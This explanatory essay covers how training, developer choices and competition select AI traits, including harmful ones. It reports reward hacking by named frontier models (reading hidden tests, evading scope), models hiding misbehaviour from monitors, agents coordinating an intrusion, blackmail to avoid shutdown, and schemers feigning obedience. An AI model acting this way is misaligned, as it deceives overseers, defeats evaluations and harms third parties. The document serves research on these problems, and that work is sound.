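# Where Adversarial Selection Pressure on AI Systems Comes From

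## What selection pressure is and when it becomes adversarial

A selection pressure is a systematic tendency to keep or copy some traits more than others. The term comes from evolutionary biology, and researchers now apply it to several processes in artificial intelligence. Training strengthens some of a model's behaviours and weakens others. Companies build on some models and retire the rest, customers adopt some products, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can imitate strategies that worked for other agents. Much of what spreads in these ways is what people wanted. But a process that keeps whatever scores or sells well can also keep deception or a drive for power if those help, along with habits that nobody intended.

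One such habit turned up in ChatGPT in November 2025, after OpenAI launched its language model GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model had become oddly familiar in tone, and a check of its verbal tics found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training for "Nerdy," one of the personalities users could choose for the chatbot. For that personality, OpenAI had used a reward signal, an automatic score meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff audited, the signal tended to score answers with a goblin or gremlin above answers to the same problem without one. Nerdy answers were 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin."

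As mentions of goblins increased during training in answers written under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which trainers reuse a model's own answers as examples for further training, so a tic rewarded in one round appears in the training data for the next. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the same tendency to mention goblins. The evidence for the spread is that the two rates rose together. OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, but the match is close and the loop is a plausible route.

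### Three conditions

Biologists usually sum up selection in three conditions, and OpenAI's goblin case meets all of them. The best-known wording is by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents his 1970 and 1978 versions together. Both require that individuals in a population differ and that the different types survive and reproduce at different rates. They also require that offspring resemble their parents, either in fitness (1970) or in the varying traits themselves (1978). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) reduces the many later formulations to a common core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness. In OpenAI's case, only some answers contained goblins, which is variation. Those answers scored higher, which is a difference in fitness. The model's weights (the numbers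 that training adjusts) and the recycled answers both passed the habit on, which is heredity.

Fitness in this sense is how much a system, version or behaviour is kept, copied or given resources, regardless of its value to people. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the conditions for selection to AI agents. Agents vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. Developers adapt new agents from earlier versions, and agents can learn from one another. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving are more likely to replace humans and other AIs. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a textbook unit on AI safety, states the last condition more carefully, saying that people copy the models that *seem* more useful, and much of the trouble starts when those models are not as useful as they seem.

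The three conditions work better as a checklist than as a definition. A variant that reproduces twice as fast as its rival will spread even if each parent leaves no more offspring. A population can also meet all three conditions without changing, because opposing pressures balance at some intermediate mix of variants. The philosopher Samir Okasha found another gap, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Carriers of a trait may have more offspring on average, and offspring may resemble their parents on average, yet the trait may not spread because the carriers with many offspring are the ones that fail to pass it on. The same could happen with a company's most popular model if the company built its next one from a different base.

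The conditions for selection can be met even when people control the process. Dog breeding meets them, and so does breeder selection of AI, in which people set the criteria and decide which systems to reproduce. Whether AI development also amounts to natural selection is a separate, disputed question.

### Design, learning and competition

Designers add a feature to a system because of what they expect it to do, whereas selection keeps or removes traits that already exist, according to how well they did. OpenAI's staff designed the Nerdy instructions and the reward signal, but nobody designed the goblins. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows the limit of selection in a mathematical model with two types of individual, one suited to a new environment and one not. If there are no individuals of the suited type at the start, selection alone never produces any. In practice,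 AI developers combine design and selection by designing a criterion and then accepting whatever meets it.

A system can also learn during its own lifetime without making any trait more common across systems. For example, a chatbot may start giving short answers to suit a user, then lose the habit when the conversation ends. If the company then trains the next version on that conversation, the new version inherits the habit, which meets the condition of inheritance. Lo and Zhao call this second case Lamarckian, after the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire. They distinguish it from the Darwinian case, in which each type's behaviour is fixed and only the types' shares of the population change.

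Selection pressure is probably most often confused with competition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that competitive pressure can exist where adaptation is impossible. Suppose two firms run trading programs that will never be changed or replaced. The programs may compete fiercely for the same trades, but there is no selection between them, because no result changes what either program does or how many copies of it exist. Selection can also occur without competition. Two variants with unlimited room to grow do not compete for anything, but if one multiplies faster, its share of the population still rises.

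### The Price equation

George Price's equation, which biologists use to split any change in a population's average into its sources, makes these distinctions easier to hold on to. Let z be 1 for a system that has the trait and 0 for a system that lacks it, so that the average of z (written z̄) is the trait's share of the population. Let w be relative fitness, a type's fitness divided by the average fitness. Then the change in share over one round is

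Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, plus the average change in the trait during transmission, with each parent weighted by its fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this equation in a few lines. It multiplies each type's share by its relative fitness, allows offspring to differ from their parents, subtracts the old average, and splits the result into a part due to changed shares and a part due to changed traits. Some philosophers use "selection" narrowly to mean only the covariance term, while Lewontin's wider sense covers the whole cycle.

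If two equally common types have fitness 1.2 and 0.8, and only the first has the trait, average fitness is 1 and selection alone raises the trait's share from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The covariance is the difference, 0.1. If every copy is faithful, the second term is zero and the share rises by the full 0.1. If one copy in ten loses the trait, say because retraining removes it, the second term is −0.06 and the share rises only to 0.54. If one copy in six loses it, the two terms cancel and the share stays at 0.5, although selection is as strong as before. A trait that holds steady across model versions may therefore be under strong selection that another process is offsetting, and it would start to spread as soon as that process stopped.

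How fast a trait would spread depends mostly on the size of the advantage it gives. With faithful copying and a constant advantage, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by the same factor each round. A trait carried by 1 percent of the population starts at a ratio of 1 to 99, so it reaches half the population once that ratio has grown 99-fold. This takes about 95 rounds at a 5 percent advantage (ln 99 / ln 1.05) and 12 rounds at a 50 percent advantage.

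| Advantage per round | Rounds to reach half, from 1% | Rounds to reach half, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 695 |
| 5% | 95 | 142 |
| 10% | 49 | 73 |
| 50% | 12 | 18 |

Rarity causes less delay than one might expect. Starting ten times rarer adds 47 rounds to the wait at a 5 percent growth advantage and only 6 at 50 percent. Lo and Zhao prove a version of this for an environment that varies at random, where the expected wait grows with the logarithm of the starting rarity divided by the growth advantage. They call the delay a "seed penalty".

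How long selection takes depends on the length of each round as much as on the number of rounds. A company that released a new model every two months would need two years for 12 rounds and almost sixteen years for 95, whereas training updates a model thousands of times in a single run. It is also a strong assumption that a trait's advantage stays constant, because some traits are advantageous only while they are rare. A trick that fools customers, for example, may stop working once everyone has met it. Such a trait settles at an intermediate share and never takes over.

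### Two levels of selection

Hammond and colleagues describe two levels of selection on AI systems. The first is gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error on a training objective. They compare this to the development of a single organism. The second is the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, which determine which finished models people use, copy or ban. They compare these choices to the forces that govern an organism's survival and reproduction.

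This is somewhat inconsistent, because they also call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's systems, and development within one organism is not normally selection. The Price equation partly resolves the inconsistency. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from a population of variants and lets them cluster ever more tightly around their average. In the limit, the population shrinks to a single set of parameters, and the selection term becomes a gradient, the slope that training follows. Natural selection and gradient descent are then special cases of one formula. Frank says explicitly that the formula is a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore justifies using one vocabulary for both, but it does not show that a training run resembles evolution in any other respect.

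In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris describe selection inside a single network, where nothing reproduces, as acting on "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does. Their example is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash brings reward, reinforcement learning (training by reward) increases that circuit's influence over the robot's actions. By their definition, a pattern is selected when it gains influence in this way.

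The two levels of selection can work against each other. The reward signal made OpenAI's models mention goblins more often, and then complaints from users and staff led the company to retire the personality responsible. The second level could correct the first because the trait was easy to see and a little annoying. People would not complain about a trait they could not see or one they enjoyed.

Hammond and colleagues also distinguish capabilities, which are what a system is able to do, from dispositions, which are its tendencies to act in a certain way across many tasks, such as honesty or vengefulness. Dispositions can be largely independent of the goal someone assigns. For example, two agents given the same instruction to negotiate a price may differ in how readily they lie. But dispositions are still linked to capabilities, since an agent may become more deceptive only after it can deceive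 reliably. Before then, lying fails and earns no reward, so a training pressure toward deception can have no effect on a weak system but make a stronger one more deceptive.

### When selection is adversarial

Selection is adversarial when it favours traits that work against the people a system should serve or others it deals with. In the Price equation, this means that the covariance between fitness and a harmful trait is positive. A harmful trait alone doesn't show that selection is adversarial, because a model can pick up a prejudice from its training text without any pressure to keep it. Strong selection isn't necessarily adversarial either, as the goblins example shows. Intent doesn't matter, so concealment that arises because it scores well is as adversarial as concealment that somebody planned.

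Selection pressure is adversarial to a particular party, since a trait that helps one party may hurt another. When a system benefits from hiding things, the overseer (the person or program that checks its work) is worse off. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which trainers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it.

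A selection pressure can harm users even when it favors behavior they like. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for satisfying its users, which pushes it toward sycophancy, and that nothing in this pressure would produce a wish to dominate. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that every selection pressure produces a drive for control, but it describes only one of several pressures. This pressure is also adversarial toward the user because, as the paper warns, a flattering conversation partner reinforces people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions.

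Spite, the wish to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, is one trait directed at rival agents. Hammond and colleagues think training could favour it where one agent's loss is another's gain. Harm can also fall on third parties, who may never have dealt with the system's owner. If two shops' pricing agents settle into keeping prices high, each agent serves its own shop well, but buyers pay more.

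### One agent or many

In a single-agent setting, a system's fitness depends only on its own results, while in a multi-agent setting it also depends on what other agents do. Many copies of one model are hard to classify this way, but the case is important. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, and they expect a small number of similar models to power many of the agents in use.

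The number of copies does not determine whether a setting is single-agent or multi-agent. If a million copies each answer a different customer and the developer scores the model on its average performance, the setting is single-agent with a million samples. Two copies bidding against each other for one contract make the setting multi-agent, even if their weights are identical. Until someone retrains the weights, selection between such copies can act only on what differs, such as their instructions or stored memories.

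A setting can also change from single-agent to multi-agent while it is running. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that gave roughly 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task each, each in its own isolated environment. The agents found a package registry that all of them could reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Brennan and colleagues say that we cannot tell from the episode how the agents acquired their behaviour.

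The behavior that works best for a single agent can be worse for a population of its copies, even if the copies never interact, because the same events affect all of them. Brennan and colleagues imagine a lineage of copies of one agent that face the same choice in every round: complete the task or observe a rule of conduct. Only the task action succeeds in 80 percent of rounds, and only the conduct action succeeds in the other 20 percent. Copies that choose correctly multiply, and the others leave no successors. Any one copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out the first time conduct is the correct choice. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if each copy chooses the task with 80 percent probability and conduct with 20 percent, although each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time.

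The exact split assumes that all copies face the same conditions and that failure is total, and Brennan and colleagues note that it can change when those assumptions are relaxed. Still, a developer who tested one copy and asked what would serve that copy best would be wrong about what selection favours in the lineage. The number of agents in a setting can also differ from the number of powers in the world. Even in a unipolar world, where one AI system or actor holds decisive power, that system might run as many copies whose fortunes depend on one another.

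## Selection by a score on a single system

Training can select a harmful trait in a system that never interacts with another agent. A score that differs from what the developer wants is enough. The system attempts a task many times, and the attempts vary. A grader, which may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests, scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Because training uses only the score, it reinforces attempts that scored well for reasons the developer would reject just as it reinforces good work.

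Programming tasks make it easy to see the gap between a score and what it is meant to measure. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how developers usually build these tasks. They take a public software project, restore it to a point before someone fixed a known bug, and give the model a description of the bug. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. But a model can also pass by deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or finding the real fix in the project's history if the developers forgot to remove it. Getting a high score in ways that defeat its purpose is called reward hacking.

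Training favours a shortcut more strongly when the task is harder to do honestly. Suppose 5 percent of a model's attempts use a shortcut that always passes. If honest attempts pass 90 percent of the time, shortcuts make up about 5.5 percent of the passing attempts, and rewarding passes barely changes how often the model uses them. If honest attempts pass only 2 percent of the time, shortcuts make up about 72 percent of the passing attempts, and the model mostly learns the shortcut.

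### Merit plus appearance

Many scores are a matter of degree, and a small calculation shows how much of a winning score comes from merit. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its merit, which is what the developer wants, and its appearance, which is everything else that affects the score. Suppose also that the two vary independently and that each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 answers beats the average score by 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5 points. Merit and appearance contribute equally to the variance, so each accounts on average for half of that lead, about 1.8 points.

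If appearance has a standard deviation of s, the winner leads in merit by 2.51/√(1 + s²), and appearance accounts for a fraction s²/(1 + s²) of the winner's lead in score.

| Standard deviation of appearance (merit = 1) | Winner's lead in score | Of which merit | Of which appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

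The winning score goes up as the grader gets worse. A developer who saw only the scores would prefer the last row, even though its winner has less than half the merit of the winner in the second row.

In this simple version, selecting harder still improves merit. The best of 10,000 answers has a merit lead of 2.7, up from 1.8, so the developer is disappointed but not harmed. Harm occurs when something that improves appearance also reduces merit. A trick that adds 2 points of appearance and removes 1 point of merit raises the score by 1, so selection favours it as much as a 1-point improvement in merit. If the graders are people, such tricks include sounding certain, hiding mistakes and flattering the reader.

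Assuming that errors follow a bell curve is also optimistic. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error, and examine whether the measure and the goal remain correlated among the top scorers. With bell-curve errors, that correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy tail), the correlation can turn negative, and stricter selection then makes the outcome worse. By their rule of thumb for heavy tails, picking anything narrower than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, and picking the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also construct a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, and there selection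 can lower the expected goal without limit. Reward hacking is somewhat similar, since a program that copies the expected answers gets full marks but does nothing useful.

Experiments on language models show a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges and trained a language model against an imperfect imitation of it. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first grew with the square root of a measure of how far the trained model had moved from its starting point, then declined. Overoptimisation is the stretch of training in which the imitation's score still rises while the gold score falls.

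### Goodhart failures with and without a second agent

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, three of which can occur when the person optimising is the only one involved.

Regressional failure is the merit-plus-appearance problem, in which selecting on an inexact measure also selects for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. This kind of failure is the easiest to correct, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores in advance. Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the target no longer holds, as when wind exceeds the speed an instrument can measure.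 This is harder to foresee, since data from the ordinary range may contain no sign of it. In causal failure, someone changes the measure without changing the target. For example, good answers may tend to be long because they are informative, but learning to write longer answers does not make a model more informative.

Adversarial failure needs a second agent that has its own goals and exploits the measure. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites Enron, which could plan power-plant maintenance to shift prices in an automated electricity market. Manheim also describes failures between agents with no hostile intent. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, once drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

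The second agent can be the system in training rather than a rival AI, once that system can work out how its grader operates and act on that knowledge. The 2022 experiments on overoptimisation did not cover this case because models at the time were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, and the researchers warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

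Older examples of gamed scores mostly involved programs that stumbled on a flaw. The researcher Victoria Krakovna's collection, which Manheim cites, includes a program that "sorted" a list by returning an empty list, one that deleted the file containing the target output, and a robot that flipped a block its designers wanted lifted. By 2025 and 2026, language models were searching for the tests and answers.

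METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard setup. In some tasks, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

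Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system without leaving the permitted scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds because the language model used to detect cheating may have missed cases. When AISI asked the models about their cheating attempts, the models called the conduct wrong less than half the time. One task was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation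 infrastructure.

Hacks are easier to detect if the experimenter plants the opportunity for them. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 programming and terminal tasks, and software recorded every access to those files. They ran five models with no warning, with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and with increasingly specific instructions, the last of which banned reading the folder.

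| Model | No warning | General warning | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates misconduct, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The conduct in the later columns is harder to excuse. In one run under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction covered reading the files but perhaps not running them.

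Roth and colleagues also found more hacking on harder tasks, as we would expect when honest attempts rarely succeed. Gui found the same after giving coding models 20 difficult tasks with the answers removed from the environment and the network cut off. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, first in the project's version history, then in deleted version-control data, then across the whole disk. Gui's scheme for rating severity may be too strict, since its most severe category includes listing installed packages, which programmers do for innocent reasons.

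A model's cheating rate can vary widely between benchmarks. Four of the models in the table hacked 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks in one other benchmark and at most 2 percent of the tasks in another. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

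These tests show that the behaviour exists, but not how the models acquired it. Gui believes the models learned it in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models. AISI found no clear relation between cheating and capability and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. That conclusion is consistent with selection but doesn't identify which rewards were responsible.

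### One behaviour, several motives

Selection by a score acts on what a system does, and quite different motives can lead to the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, Alignment Forum, December 2025) considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a grading model. It describes three kinds of motives that would gain the most influence if training selected perfectly for that reward.

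Fitness-seekers want the reward itself or something close to it, such as remaining in use. Schemers want something else, such as long-term power, and earn reward because being selected would help them get it later. A "kludge" is a patchwork of narrower drives, perhaps one for passing tests and another for pleasing the grading model, that together produce high-scoring behaviour. All three could write the same code in training and then behave differently in deployment. Schemers would try to gain power. Fitness-seekers would probably keep following local pressures, while a kludge might behave much as it did in training or do something unexpected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from January 2026, argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seekers apply equally to other fitness-seekers.

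If the reward is flawed, the motive the developer intended is not among the fittest. For example, a model that wants only to write correct code loses points whenever a test is wrong. The intended motive may survive anyway, because training does not optimise perfectly. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without certain hacks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. They also consider how likely each motive is in the first place, apart from its fitness. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely. But a schemer has to reason from its goal to the reward each time, so fitness-seekers have an advantage if training favours quick reasoning.

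Developers also select among finished models by testing them. In one test, sometimes called an "honest test", they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and exposes itself, but a model that wants influence in deployment refuses in order to stay in use. More generally, penalising only the misbehaviour that developers detect can favour misbehaviour they miss, so METR could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible faults.

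Mallen and Shlegeris propose a way to reason about motives and report no experiment. They concede that early accidents in training could matter more than fitness. For example, a model penalised a few times for a crude hack might never discover a subtle version that would have been rewarded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026) adds that the most important omission is the effect of an AI's reflection on what it wants.

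### Harsh environments in place of rivals

Training can favor hoarding even when an agent has no competitors. In *Multi-agent safety*, the researcher Richard Ngo writes mostly about agents that train together, but he notes at the start that a complex environment could present a lone agent with challenges that play the same role as other agents. For example, if a simulated agent needs food and the supply fails unpredictably, stockpiling gets it through the shortages, so training strengthens stockpiling even though no other agent wants the food.

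Ngo worries about what happens when such an agent moves to a new job. Suppose it learned to amass resources over a very long period of training, and developers then briefly train it to run a company, where they do not want it to hoard for itself. It might lose the drive, or it might conclude that the best way to gain resources in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thinks feigned obedience is more likely because it takes only one further inference, whereas losing the drive means undoing something that training reinforced many times. Ngo proposes rewarding obedience to human instructions during the long early training, including instructions that conflict with the agent's existing drives. One commenter objected that the agent might learn to obey merely as another way to get resources. Ngo shared the concern but hoped that starting early would make a large difference.

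The argument relies on an analogy with human evolution, and no experiment supports it. A harsh environment also only partly substitutes for rivals. A drought has no preferences that an agent could frustrate, so scarcity alone gives the agent no reason to become spiteful.

### Scores that select good traits

Reinforcement can also strengthen traits that people want, and the best-controlled evidence on how reward affects a model's character comes from an attempt to do this. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model then generated difficult conversations, each with criteria for a good answer, across twelve fields including health, law and engineering. The researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement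 learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained the same amount on the usual data alone.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations of safety, honesty and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. A model whose 5 percent consisted only of health conversations still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less reward hacking, it scored 0.400 against 0.136 for the comparison model. Earlier researchers had found the reverse effect, that training a model to cheat can make it misbehave more broadly.

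To find out whether the conversations or the reward produced the effect, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. OpenAI's account of the goblins lacked this kind of comparison. The difference between the two models is strong evidence that the selection came from the reward.

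Other explanations account for only part of the gain. The trait-trained model refused more often than the other model, in 23.9 percent of answers on the alignment evaluations against 13.2 percent, and in 2.7 percent of everyday chats against 1.5 percent. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered. It might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. The researchers do not rule this out, but the model also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points. The model also held up better when they later trained it to give bad medical advice. However, they compared it with a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general.

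The study is evidence against the claim that optimising a score must corrupt a model, but a grader that rewards truthfulness can still only reward answers that look truthful to it, so an answer that fools it earns the same reward as an honest one. The traits also had to coexist with whatever the other 95 percent of training rewarded.

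## Traits that come from training data or accompany a rewarded trait

A language model has tendencies before anyone rewards its answers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of web pages, books and code (pretraining), then train it to be a good assistant (post-training). It can inherit a trait from the pretraining text, whether people or other models wrote it. It can also acquire a correlated trait, which earns no reward itself but spreads because it accompanies a trait that does. Someone who checked whether any post-training reward favoured deception could miss deception that arose in either way.

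### Inheritance from text

Pretraining is selection in one sense, because it strengthens whatever computations predict text well. To predict novels and forum arguments, a model has to imitate spiteful people as accurately as generous ones, so pretraining selects for the ability to imitate both but does not determine which the finished assistant will resemble. It mostly supplies a range of possible conduct for post-training to act on, and the pretraining text affects how common each kind of conduct is when post-training begins.

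In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how much the text matters. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI and hostile depictions of other intelligent non-humans, about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The last two got ordinary text plus machine-written articles, stories and lectures about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1 percent of their training. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

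The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. One question asks an AI that is designing its successor whether to make it follow the developers' specification or secretly share the AI's own values. The machine-written documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

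| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and almost all of it carried over to the other questions. Bad examples added six points on the matched questions and nothing on the others. Tice and colleagues use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the idea that depictions of misaligned AI make models less aligned. The second row is better evidence for this idea, although a model that has read almost nothing about AI may also fail to see why the misaligned action is tempting. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences could be chance.

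All four models then went through the same post-training, which used example conversations and comparisons between answers but no reinforcement learning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples was less misaligned than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad examples only late in training, some of the harm lasted, so both the timing and the amount of the text seem to matter.

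The protection from a better start depends on what post-training rewards. If we treat the misaligned rate as a trait's share of a population, cutting it from 45 to 9 percent delays the spread of a trait with a constant 5 percent advantage by about 43 rounds, but one with a 50 percent advantage by only about five. A trait with no effect on reward would stay near its starting share. Cleaning up the training text should therefore help most with traits that post-training neither rewards nor punishes.

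Traces of pretraining also show up in commercial models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a test in which someone wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending partway through a sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model finished the sentence by naming its goal as making paperclips, the stock goal of a runaway AI in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this goal. Because the opening forced the model to name some secret goal, the test shows that the answer came from pretraining but not that Claude wanted paperclips.

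Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a more serious failure. In fictional workplace dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged this. They now think the main cause was that nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on how its pretraining text had led it to expect an AI in a dramatic story to behave. In one dilemma that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, with no other change, reduced the misbehaviour.

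### Human habits in conflict

Some human writing could teach a model habits that make conflicts worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes a persona as a bundle of traits that are correlated in the pretraining data. It raises concerns about sadism and spite, because a powerful AI that wanted people to suffer could do more harm than one that was indifferent to them. It also suggests that personas may help explain why Microsoft's Bing Chat briefly threatened users and started arguments about the date.

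A model could learn vengefulness the same way. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model might portray its assistant as resenting forced labour, because a person in that position would, and then portray it sabotaging its developer in revenge. This could happen whether or not the assistant has feelings. A model might also learn to treat every negotiation as zero-sum, because people often argue about bargaining in those terms.

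These explanations are possibilities more than findings, and a model's behaviour in a dispute rarely reveals where that behaviour came from. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The model might have learned this from accounts of ruthless businesspeople, but the instruction to maximise profit could explain it just as well.

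Inheriting traits from training data is more like selection when the text comes from earlier models. Marks and colleagues note that information about past chatbots appears to influence the characters that current ones adopt. If people mostly share an AI system's most alarming answers, the next model learns from a biased sample, and people have in effect selected which of the first model's behaviours it learns from. A similar loop formed inside OpenAI, where recycled answers spread the goblins.

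### Traits that accompany a rewarded one

Training a model to show one trait can also give it others. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the essay by Marks and colleagues, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, though neither would help it pass a coding test.

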